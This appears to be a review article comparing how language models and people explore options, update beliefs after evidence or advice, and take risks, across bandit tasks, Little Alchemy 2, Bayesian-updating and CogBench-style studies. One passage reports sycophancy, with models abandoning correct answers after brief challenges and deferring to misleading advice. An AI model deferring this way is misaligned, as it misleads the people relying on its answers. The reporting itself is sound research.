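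People and reasoning models differ in their strategy parameters. People act on their beliefs about equally when sampling and when giving a final answer, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning does so mainly when answering. For a subject with the beliefs from the 15-round game, 44 percent for A and 29 percent for C, the fitted values for people imply a 57 percent chance of naming A as the final answer and a 58 percent chance of pressing it in the last sampling round, with all buttons available. For GPT-5, the corresponding chances are 63 percent and 37 percent.

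These parameters should also be interpreted with caution. The best possible player has no habit, but like the standard bandit algorithms, it appears to have one. Its fitted tendency to repeat its last press is 0.65, compared with 0.06 for people. The sampling parameter for gpt-oss-20b fell with extended reasoning even though its sampling improved, probably because a high value helps little when the model's memory is so distorted.

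Guiomar and colleagues also tested Centaur, a pair of Llama models that other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. This training did not produce the human strategy. Both models scored close to chance, no better than comparable Llama models without the training.

### A game with 720 elements

Bandit tasks list every option in advance. Pan and colleagues instead used Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements two at a time to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. A pair always gives the same result, so repeating a failed attempt is pointless. The human data came from 29,493 players.

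OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached an average of 177 elements, compared with 42 for people and 35 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level. It repeated fewer combinations than the models without built-in reasoning, but its new combinations failed more often than people's or o1's.

To compare strategies, Pan and colleagues estimated how strongly two quantities influenced each choice. The first is uncertainty, which is high for elements the player has rarely used:

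$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{t_e + 1}}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of attempts and $t_e$ is the number that used element $e$. This uncertainty term closely resembles UCB's bonus. After 100 attempts, the uncertainty is 2.1 for an unused element and 0.7 for one used eight times.

The second quantity is empowerment, the extent to which an action opens up further possibilities. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so making "human" is far more empowering. The empowerment of combining $A$ and $B$ is

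$$E(A,B) = P(\text{success}) \sum_i P(\text{result is } i)\,E(i)$$

where $E(i)$ reflects what the player could later make with element $i$. If a pair had a 50 percent chance of producing "human", and the values were simply the numbers of new elements, its empowerment would be about 41. A pair certain to produce "alien" would score 1. The probabilities came from a neural network that earlier researchers had built to study human players, and Pan and colleagues adjusted the values after successes and failures.

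People used both uncertainty and empowerment, while the models without built-in reasoning relied mainly on uncertainty. Raising the sampling temperature made these models repeat fewer failed pairs, but most of the new pairs they tried also failed. This is expected in a game where about one pair in 75 works, because trying more varied pairs helps little unless the player has some idea of which things combine.

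### What o1 may have known

General knowledge can suggest which items to combine. In one written trace, DeepSeek-R1 considered combining "city" and "water" because they might produce a port or a harbour. The attempt failed, but the guess was sensible. People use the same kind of knowledge, so it does not make the comparison with them unfair, although a language model has read far more than any human player.

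A bigger problem is that o1 may have seen the game's recipes in training, since players have published lists of them online. A model that recalled recipes would appear to explore very well when it was only remembering. It would also appear to seek empowerment, because the formula multiplies an element's value by the chance that the combination succeeds, and remembered recipes always succeed.

GPT-4o's low score is some evidence against this explanation, since it probably learned from much of the same text as o1. But a model may need reasoning to recall a recipe and check it against the elements it has. A version of the game with invented recipes would rule out recall, and one with meaningless element names would also rule out help from general knowledge. Without such a test, the 177 elements show that o1 was very good at this game, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it would explore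 an unfamiliar one.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The human players made 159 attempts each on average. Since an attempt normally adds at most one element, o1 must have played longer than the average person to reach 177, which may explain some of its lead. GPT-4o's deficit is uncertain too. With a prompt that added step-by-step reasoning, self-checking and strategy hints, it averaged 43 elements, one more than people. Pan and colleagues treat this as no significant improvement (p = 0.30), but with so few runs, a real improvement of eight elements could easily go undetected.

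The paper describes DeepSeek-R1's strategy as more human-like because its written reasoning reviews combinations and past attempts at length, while GPT-4o's is short. It analyses only the models' reasoning this way, so calling the strategy human-like relies on an assumption about how people think while playing.

### Different tasks, different searches

The three studies use "exploration" for activities that can require opposite choices. With two stable machines, exploring means trying the one the player knows less about, and with four drifting machines, it means returning to those whose last result is out of date. In the button task, Guiomar and colleagues proved that the best policy at their settings is always to press the available button that already looks most likely to be biased, so a subject who kept choosing the least familiar button would gather worse evidence. Little Alchemy 2 mostly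 rewards predicting which untried pair will work.

A single tendency could therefore look like a success in one task and a failure in another. Several reasoning models tried the unfamiliar machine more readily than people did, and in the button task reasoning models spread their presses more widely than people. Both results would follow if these models checked alternatives more than people do. The evidence for this is thin because the studies mostly tested different models. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned up. It explored only slightly more than people did in the two-machine task, but its sampling loss in the button task was three times theirs.

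Scores are a poor guide to whether a model searches as people do. DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same regret as people with the four drifting machines, but its fitted pattern was very different. In the button task, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning succeeded about 63 percent of the time, close to the human 61 percent, but it gathered weaker evidence than people did and interpreted it more accurately. In Little Alchemy 2, o1 scored so far above the human average that its score hardly suggests human-like exploration.

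The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 is among the newest. The horizon task would be a useful next test for current reasoning models because it could distinguish planned exploration from a fixed preference for unfamiliar options.

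## Whether models revise stated beliefs as people do

A learning rate fitted to choices measures a subject's beliefs only indirectly. With language models, researchers can also measure beliefs directly, from a percentage in the answer or from the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. They can then compare these beliefs with those Bayes' rule implies, without fitting a learning model to choices, the step that made Godara's unbiased learner look biased.

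For two possible answers, A and B, and new evidence $x$, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)}}_{\text{new odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}}_{\text{old odds}}$$

Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of A, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks B. The adviser would pick B 30 percent of the time if A were correct and 70 percent of the time if B were, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The model's odds on A should fall to 1.7 to 1, which is 63 percent confidence. If the adviser picks A instead, the ratio is 2.33 and the model's confidence should rise to 90 percent.

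Under-reaction means changing a belief by less than Bayes' rule requires, and over-reaction means changing it by more. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe a common way to model both, Grether's model, which adds two exponents:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{likelihood ratio})^{c} \times (\text{old odds})^{d}$$

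Bayes' rule is the case where $c$ and $d$ are both 1. In the example with the disagreeing adviser, a $c$ of 2 would reduce confidence to 42 percent, and a $c$ of 0.5 would reduce it only to 72 percent. A $d$ below 1 means the subject gives too little weight to its prior belief.

### Changing an answer after advice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google DeepMind, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then presented advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The researchers had invented this adviser and made it agree, disagree or give no answer. They measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answer letters, rescaled to match how often the model was right.

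The second prompt either showed the model its original answer or replaced it with "xx". Hiding the answer lets researchers separate attachment to an earlier choice from the response to advice. They can't do this with people, who remember what they chose, but they can hide a language model's answer from it and still have a record of its initial confidence.

The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its initial answer in 13 percent of trials when it was shown that answer and in 33 percent when it was not. When the answer was shown and the adviser gave none, the model never changed it. Showing the model its answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this added no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias and compare it to a similar tendency in people.

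They also tested three simpler explanations. When they inserted a wrong answer to a trivial question about even numbers, Gemma changed it 75 percent of the time, so it was not just copying. The bias persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so it did not depend on the prompt overriding knowledge from training. But the bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the original answer to another language model.

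Disagreement lowered Gemma's confidence much more than agreement raised it. This alone does not show a bias, because in the example above Bayes' rule also requires a fall of 17 points after disagreement and a rise of only 10 after agreement. Kumaran and colleagues therefore divided each observed change by the one Bayes' rule required. With the answer hidden, Gemma 12B's ratio averaged 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.10 for supporting advice. The ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for the larger Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. At Gemma 12B's average ratios, confidence in the example would fall to 37 percent after disagreement instead of 63, and rise to 91 percent after agreement instead of 90.

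The measure leaves more room for over-reaction to opposing advice, because confidence can't exceed 100 percent. In the example, the largest possible ratio is 1.9 for supporting advice and 4.8 for opposing advice. The confidence levels at which Gemma gave up a hidden answer don't have this problem. A Bayesian should switch when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy, but Gemma switched at much higher confidence. If the advice left Gemma's odds even at the point where it switched half the time, its odds before the advice show how strongly it weighed that advice.

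| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence below which a Bayesian switches | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time | Proper odds for the advice | Odds implied by Gemma's switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 1 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 60% | 92% | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 70% | 96% | 2.3 | 24 |

In the top row, Gemma changed answers it had been fairly confident in when an adviser disagreed, even though the adviser was right half the time and so provided no information. Random variation accounts for part of this, since Gemma also changed about one hidden answer in eight when it received no advice.

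### Coherence across model size and over time

Kumaran and colleagues told the model how reliable the evidence was. Reliability is rarely given in everyday language, so in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) estimated it from the models' own probabilities. In one example, a speaker states a preference for reading social observers and then names a favourite author. The researchers measured how much the stated preference shifted the model's odds from Shakespeare to Jane Austen. They compared this shift with the likelihood ratio, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the stated preference after each author's name.

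Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{BCC} = \text{Corr}\left(\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)},\ \log\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\right)$$

In models trained only to predict text, the correlation coefficient rose with size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. The correlation between this coefficient and the logarithm of model size was 0.91. But the coefficient does not measure how large the updates are, so a model that always moved a third of the proper distance would still score 1. The slopes, which would be 1 if the updates were the right size, were between 0.30 and 0.48, so all the models moved too little. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 3.

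Imran and colleagues suspect that the models updated too little because the evidence phrases were much less probable than the names. Noise in the estimated likelihood ratios would also flatten the slope, so some of the apparent under-updating may be measurement error. Imran and colleagues did not test people, chat models or models with more than 15 billion parameters.

Models get worse at updating their beliefs over a long interaction. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had models play a simple game repeatedly against an opponent of one of two types. Suppose one type plays action A 70 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Seeing A should then multiply the odds on the first type by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, in round 15 as much as in round 1, whereas the estimates of Godara's learner should move less as evidence accumulates.

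Sobotka and colleagues measured both the beliefs the models stated and those decoded from the models' internal activations. The decoded beliefs were usually more accurate. In Llama 3.1 70B, the decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. By round 10, their coherence coefficient had fallen below half its starting value. The coefficient for stated beliefs started lower and also declined. The opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to decode from Llama's activations, much as people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

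### The same evidence in a different order

Bayes' rule gives the same final odds whatever order the evidence comes in. Cheng and colleagues tested whether language models' verdicts are also unaffected by order, using trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The models acted as the court and received the evidence in three parts, with either the most or the least incriminating part first. All the models convicted more often when the most incriminating evidence came first, even when prompted to follow Bayes' rule.

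Cheng and colleagues call this a primacy bias, in which models discount later evidence that contradicts an early impression. But they also report that conviction rates dropped sharply when weaker evidence followed strong evidence, which suggests that the models gave the later evidence considerable weight. The rates they list in detail come from the first round, where GPT-5 convicted in 87 percent of cases after reading the most incriminating part and in 22 percent after reading the least incriminating. A Bayesian's verdicts would also differ at that point because it would have seen different evidence, so only the verdicts after all three parts can show an order effect.

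Instructions considerably changed how the models updated their beliefs. An instruction to stay close to its prior belief lowered GPT-5's first-round conviction rate after the most incriminating part from 87 to 26 percent. An instruction to over-infer from evidence raised the rate after the least incriminating part from 22 to 40 percent. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, followed such instructions unreliably. These results support the view that the prompt determines the updating strategy, at least in larger models.

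### Doctors, nurses and a ceiling

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, compared language models directly with people by repeating experiments that Cao and colleagues published in 2019. The subject learns that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and estimates how likely each is to be the doctor. The subject then learns that one of them has performed surgery and estimates again. The subject also estimates what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses perform surgery, which gives the likelihood ratio.

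People, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all came close to Bayes' rule. But in at least 99 percent of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the correct answer always 100 percent, so the models could not over-react. Claude answered 100 percent in all 210 trials when it estimated these percentages first, but its median answer was 95 percent when it estimated them last. The order had a smaller effect on people. The models' near-Bayesian answers therefore show that they can apply a firm rule, but reveal little about how they weigh uncertain evidence.

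Cao and colleagues had also found that people condemn others for using the same statistics. In this part of the experiment, both a man and a woman have performed surgery, and "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. On 1-to-7 scales of intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice, people gave Person X median ratings of 3 to 4, GPT-4o gave 2 and Claude gave 1. Both models had just used gender base rates themselves in a parallel problem about pilots.

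Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but rating the statement as inaccurate is consistent with the models' own estimates about nurses. If nurses never perform surgery, then both people are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. People thought that some nurses do perform surgery, so the same rating is harder to justify in their case. The models' harsh ratings for fairness and justice probably also reflect training against sexist statements.

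### Confirming outcomes and contrary advice

In bandit tasks, language models appear to learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices than from outcomes that contradict them. When given advice, however, they gave too much weight to contrary evidence. People's reactions to advice seem closer to how models learn in bandit tasks. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which a partner's agreement raised people's confidence more than disagreement lowered it. People also considered the strength of confirming opinions but not that of opposing ones.

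One possible explanation is that bandit prompts show the model its own earlier choices. Seeing its answer raises a model's confidence regardless of the new evidence, so the effect resembles a habit of repeating choices. When Gemma 12B could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, this boost more than offset its over-reaction to the disagreement, and the model ended about 9 points more confident than Bayes' rule implies. A researcher who saw only this condition would conclude that Gemma underweights contrary evidence. The choice-supportive bias also disappeared when someone else had supplied the answer, as Claude's asymmetry did in the casinos when someone else played. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's confidence ended 25 points too low after disagreement even when its answer was visible.

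Models may also respond differently to an adviser's opinion than to a slot machine's payout, because chat models are trained to satisfy the people they talk to. This training can make them defer too readily to users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Citing earlier work, *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models often abandon a correct answer after a brief challenge. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that changing the stated author of an answer changed its rating. They also found that misleading advice made GPT-4.1-mini reach its goal on a map about 14 percentage points less often, even though it could see the whole map.

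Kumaran and colleagues doubt that sycophancy is enough to explain why models over-weight disagreement, because a sycophantic model should over-weight agreement too. This argument is not decisive, since a model that already holds an answer has little room to defer to someone who shares it. Stronger evidence comes from tasks in which the model has no one to please. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models over-reacted to new measurements in every data set tested. People over-react to plain signals too. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) estimates that people reacted to draws from an urn about twice as strongly as Bayes' rule requires.

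Models can also over-weight contrary evidence without having made an earlier choice. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) gave models a prior belief about the quality of a car and then a message of known reliability. The models under-reacted to messages that agreed with the prior and over-reacted to those that contradicted it. The researchers note that the same pattern appears in some human studies.

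A subject that gives too little weight to its prior would make both errors, even if it weighted contrary and supporting evidence equally. With $c$ at 1 and $d$ at 0.5 in Grether's model, a subject that starts at 80 percent moves to only 82 percent, instead of 90, after a 70-percent-reliable message that supports its belief. After a message that contradicts its belief, it drops to 46 percent instead of 63. With $c$ at about 1.7 and $d$ at about 0.65, the model reproduces Gemma's average reactions in the earlier example.

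But Gemma's confidence stayed close to its initial level when it received no advice, so it would have to neglect the prior only when new evidence arrives. Neglecting the prior also can't explain Gemma's response to the adviser who was right half the time. That adviser's answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so neglecting the prior can only move the odds towards even, never past even. Something about the contradiction itself must have affected Gemma. It may have deferred to the adviser, or tended to repeat the answer that the prompt mentioned last.

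*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a demand-forecasting task in which people over-reacted to recent data when demand was stable and under-reacted when it was unstable. Language models made errors in the same directions, but reacted less than people in both settings. Because the direction of the error can depend on stability, a bandit task and an advice task can produce opposite errors without contradicting each other, and neither error is necessarily a general trait of the model.

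A bandit task with stated beliefs would test these explanations more directly. After each payout, researchers would ask the model to estimate each machine's chance of winning and compare its answers with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Half of the prompts would present the plays as the model's own and half as someone else's, with identical payouts. If the asymmetry appeared only for the model's own plays, attachment to its choices would be the likely cause. If it appeared in neither condition, the fitted learning rates would be doubtful.

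### Optimistic forecasts and optimistic learning

Optimistic learning means raising a belief too easily and lowering it too slowly, whereas an optimistic forecast is a belief that is too high. A learner with Claude's lopsided learning rates could expect nothing from a machine at first and become optimistic after one win, while a learner with equal rates could start far too hopeful and become accurate.

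Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, studied forecasts. They asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. Each scenario's score is

$$\text{Skew} = P_{\text{success}} - (100 - P_{\text{failure}})$$

Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4 to 17 points, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−8) had negative scores. When a scenario stated the probability, the bias disappeared.

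However, the formula equals $P_{\text{success}} + P_{\text{failure}} - 100$, so it does not measure optimism, and swapping the two estimates leaves the score unchanged. In an example from the paper's introduction, a model gives a start-up a 70 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of failure, which produces a "pessimistic" score of −15. A model that overestimates success and underestimates failure by the same amount scores zero. The positive scores show that most models gave the two outcomes a combined probability above 100 percent, perhaps because they tend to rate as plausible whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise this when they separate the two estimates. GPT-5.4-mini, with a score of 13, rated both success and failure above 50 percent on average. The study also had no human comparison group.

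Another of their tests, which is closer to learning, added one sentence of good or bad news to a scenario. Good news raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, while bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. Sonnet therefore responded more to good news even though its forecasts had a negative score. But the sentences were not matched for strength. Ten years of industry experience may be better evidence for a founder's success than a lack of start-up experience is against it. Five models also made a more basic error, moving their estimates in the opposite direction to the added evidence in 27 to 47 percent of tests.

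## Whether larger and newer models behave more like people

Much of the early work used GPT-3, Claude v1.3 and early versions of GPT-4, so its results may not hold for later models. "More human-like" could also mean that a model's fitted parameters are closer to the human average, that it makes the same errors as people, or that it better predicts what a person will choose. Newer models are more human-like on some of these measures and less so on others.

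### CogBench

*CogBench*, by Coda-Forno and colleagues, was the first broad comparison. It tested 35 models from 2023 and earlier in seven experiments, using ten measures of behaviour.

| Experiment | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Judging which urn a ball came from | Weight on prior belief; weight on evidence |
| Horizon task | Directed exploration; random exploration |
| Two machines that swap payouts every 18 to 22 trials | Metacognition (how well confidence matches accuracy) |
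| Four casinos | Learning rate; asymmetric updating |
| Two-step task | Planning |
| Less money now or more later | Preference for early rewards |
| Inflating a balloon that may burst | Risk-taking |

In the two-step task, the subject picks a spaceship to one of two planets, and 30 percent of the time it lands on the other one. Suppose a ship bound for planet Y lands on X and the subject finds treasure there. A subject who plans will pick the ship to X next time, while one who just repeats rewarded choices will pick the ship to Y again.

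Coda-Forno and colleagues scaled every measure so that a random chooser scores 0 and the average person scores 1. A score of 2 is as far from the average person as a score of 0. None of the seven well-known models they discuss in detail was human-like on most of the ten measures. GPT-4 planned significantly more than people did. In the balloon task, models either took no risk or risked everything. Every one of the seven except Google's text-bison showed very strong asymmetric updating in the casinos.

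To separate the effects of size and training, Coda-Forno and colleagues used a multilevel regression. In outline, it predicts the score $y_m$ of model $m$ from that model's features:

$$y_m = b_0 + b_1\,\text{size}_m + b_2\,\text{feedback}_m + \dots + u_{g(m)} + \varepsilon_m$$

A base model and all the versions developers made from it share the term $u_{g(m)}$. Llama 2 70B and its chat version have the same size and the same $u$, so a difference between their scores must come from the later training or from noise. The chat version had both human-feedback training (RLHF) and training on conversations, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Only four of the 35 models had conversational training without RLHF.

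Larger models scored better across the tasks (a coefficient of 0.28) and planned more (0.48). The amount of training data and extra training on code had no clear effect on scores or planning. The uncertainty printed for the 0.28 coefficient is 0.39, which would make the coefficient indistinguishable from zero, but this is probably a misprint for 0.039, which fits the test statistic beside it.

RLHF raised metacognition (0.46). The score for each trial is

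$$1 - (\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence})^2$$

where accuracy is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. This score also rewards simply being right more often. A subject whose confidence is nearly always 0.9 averages 0.91 if it is right 90 percent of the time and 0.67 if it is right 60 percent of the time, although it knows equally little about which choices are wrong. Some of the apparent gain in metacognition could therefore be a gain in accuracy.

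### Two answers on human-feedback training

CogBench's best-known conclusion is that RLHF makes models more human-like. Coda-Forno and colleagues reached it separately from the regression, by treating each model's ten measures as a point in space and calculating its distance from the human point. Models with RLHF were 11.7 percent closer on average.

This comparison does not adjust for size or model family. Of the 35 models, 11 had feedback training, including two Claude models trained on feedback from AI. Five of those 11 were large commercial systems, compared with only one of the other 24. The greater similarity could come from some other difference between commercial models and small open ones.

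A later study with several of the same researchers, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. They collected records of experiments with 208,021 people in a data set called Psych-201. They gave language models the transcript of a real person's session and measured the probability that the models assigned to each of that person's responses. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower scores mean better predictions. A response that was assigned a probability of 60 percent scores 0.51, and one assigned 10 percent scores 2.30.

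Binz and colleagues compared base models with further-trained versions of the same models, which keeps size and original training the same. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. The effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. The further-trained models were also less accurate at picking the most likely human response, so greater determinism alone could not explain the result.

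CogBench has the model make its own choices and compares the averages with people's, while Psych-201 asks the model to continue someone else's choices. A model could predict an optimistic learner well without learning optimistically itself. Adding the person's age, nationality, diagnoses and similar details did not improve predictions, changing them by at most 0.02 standard deviations, even though assigning ages to Vicuna had shifted its own exploration.

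The effect of further training also depends on the task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and further-trained models predicted human decisions. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the further-trained model in 22. The further-trained models predicted better in one-shot games, by about four to one, in choices between lotteries, by about two to one, and in the first round of the longer games.

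Shapira and colleagues argue that further training teaches models what people should do, and that this predicts behaviour well until players react to each other. Bandit tasks also have a history of earlier rounds, but there is no other player to retaliate against or build trust with, so it isn't clear which result applies to them.

### Human-like preferences and rational beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models classic questions from psychology, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. They tested a large model, a smaller one and an older one from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama), and asked each question 100 times.

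One preference question has two scenarios. In the first, you receive 1,000 dollars and choose between a 50 percent chance of another 1,000 and a certain 500. In the second, you receive 2,000 dollars and choose between a 50 percent chance of losing 1,000 and a certain loss of 500. The final amounts are the same in both scenarios, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same choices in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B always took the certain option in both scenarios.

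The belief questions have correct answers. A well-known one asks whether a large or a small hospital has more days on which over 60 percent of the babies are boys. The small hospital does, because small samples vary more, but many people see no difference. Such days make up about 15 percent of the total with 15 births a day, and about 7 percent with 45. On the first of three tests of sample size, the four large models answered questions like this correctly in at least 88 percent of runs. They also always avoided the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak of one outcome makes the other more likely.

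The table shows how the share of each kind of answer changed, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Human-like answers | Rational answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, newer against older | +27 | −23 |
| Preferences, larger against smaller | +22 (not significant) | −33 |
| Beliefs, newer against older | −33 | +41 |
| Beliefs, larger against smaller | −16 | +24 |

Bini and colleagues suggest that RLHF makes preferences more human and that more data and computing power make beliefs more accurate. Better recall of textbooks could also produce both trends, because textbooks give the right answers to the belief questions and describe how people answer the preference questions. One of the belief questions is the card puzzle that GPT-3 solved in its familiar form but failed when the cards were in another order. The size of the trend in preferences is also uncertain, because there were only six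 preference questions.

Bini and colleagues also used two tasks that are closer to real financial decisions, and a model can't answer these from a textbook. In the first, models saw a chart of past values and forecast the next ones. The values followed

$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random and $\rho$ is the share of each value that carries over. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10. People forecast as if $\rho$ were higher than it is, and so did the smaller models. The larger ones came close to the true value when forecasting one step ahead, but they made the human error five steps ahead, and also one step ahead after being told the formula.

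The second task asked how much to invest in a stock after seeing its price chart. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show good returns. Bini and colleagues report that larger models depended more on this visual salience, as people do. But the smaller GPT and Gemini models invested less in such stocks, and in the larger ones the effect was only closer to zero (it went from −0.011 to −0.002 for GPT and from −0.030 to −0.008 for Gemini). Only the larger Claude model clearly invested more in them, so this task is weak support for the trend in preferences.

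The "newer" models here date from 2023 and 2024. The size comparison is imprecise because it treats GPT-4o as a smaller GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published either model's size and GPT-4o came out later.

### Four GPT models in a gambling task

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four successive GPT models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) with 747 people. Each model played 30 sessions of 90 choices between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every choice stated the amounts and the odds, so the task measures attitudes to risk, not learning.

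Newer models gambled more, and GPT-4.1's overall rate was indistinguishable from people's. It was also close to the 55 percent of a player who always maximises the average payoff, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether GPT-4.1 had become more like people or better at maximising the average payoff.

The fitted parameters give mixed evidence. Two of them measure approach and avoidance, the tendencies to accept gambles that offer gains and to avoid gambles that threaten losses, whatever the amounts. If the amounts alone give a 50 percent chance of gambling, an approach parameter of 0.2 raises it to 60 percent. GPT-4.1 was close to people on both parameters.

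Loss aversion went the other way. The parameter $\lambda$, which is the weight on losses relative to gains (1 is neutral), fell from 2.72 in GPT-3.5 to 0.57 in GPT-4.1, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were close to the human value. Leaving aside the curvature in the fitted model, a player with a $\lambda$ of 2.72 will risk losing at most 15 points for an equal chance of winning 40, and a player with 0.57 will risk up to 70. The fitting procedure did not allow values below 0.5, so most of GPT-4.1's sessions must have been near that limit, and the exact figure means little. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also chose more consistently than people.

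The models rated their happiness every two or three choices. Like people, they gave higher ratings after gains than after losses, but all four had higher baseline ratings than people. Earlier outcomes also affected the ratings of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for longer than they affected people's. Wang and colleagues had predicted that newer models would become more human-like. Their results support this for approach and avoidance but contradict it for loss aversion, consistency and the persistence of mood.

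### Better scores and different errors

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and 360 people on uncertainty, risk and rule-switching, with 120 people per test. The five models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models usually did better than people, though Gemini did worse on the risk test.

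In that test, the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player sees ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a coin, then picks a colour and bets between 5 and 95 percent of the current score. People bet about 25 percent when the boxes were split 6 to 4 and much more when they were split 9 to 1. The models' bets varied less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90 percent at every split.

Li and colleagues point out that weak adjustment to risk is a sign of cognitive dysfunction in people. But always betting the maximum gives the highest average score, which is the standard of optimal play in their study. It is also dangerous, because one wrong guess at 95 percent wipes out nearly everything. For long-run growth, the best share to bet is

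$$f = 2p - 1$$

where $p$ is the chance of being right. This gives 20 percent at 6 to 4 and 80 percent at 9 to 1, which resembles what people did. Whether the models or the people made the better bets therefore depends on the goal.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task tests rule-switching. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice after eight correct matches in a row. Four of the models made more errors by sticking to the old rule than errors of other kinds, while people did the reverse. The models' pattern is partly a result of playing well, so it isn't clear evidence of rigidity. Even a perfect player has to make one error with the old rule to discover that it has changed, and then picks the wrong one of the two remaining rules half the time. An ideal player would therefore make roughly two errors with the old rule for every error of another kind.

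The third test was the Iowa Gambling Task, which uses four decks of cards to study choice under uncertainty. All five models outperformed people. In the last ten rounds, people chose the two good decks about equally often, whereas each model favoured one of them. Li and colleagues also found that the models had higher "learning rates". In the equation they fitted, this parameter is the share of a deck's old value that carries over to the next round, so a higher value means a longer memory, whereas in the Rescorla-Wagner model it would mean faster updating.

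*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on the same task, using other models and a different equation. People combined past outcomes over a longer period than DeepSeek-V3 and two GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu did. In both studies, models chose more consistently than people, and the successful ones earned more.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models beat the full group of 1,763 students and matched the 48 who had earned the most. The researchers excluded two of the six model conditions because the models just repeated fixed patterns. This exclusion raises the models' average, so both comparisons need some caution. Picking students by their final earnings also partly selects for luck.

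A model that does better than people is often less like them. People make noisy choices, so a model that always picks the better deck will earn more than they do but match their choices less closely.

### Which results researchers have rerun

CogBench repeated two of the early experiments on more models. It found the same asymmetry in the casino task and the same lack of exploration in the horizon task in most of the well-known models it tested, but these all date from 2023 or earlier. The newest model in Schubert and colleagues' follow-up was Claude-3 Haiku, from 2024. Hayes and colleagues found relative value bias in models from the same period.

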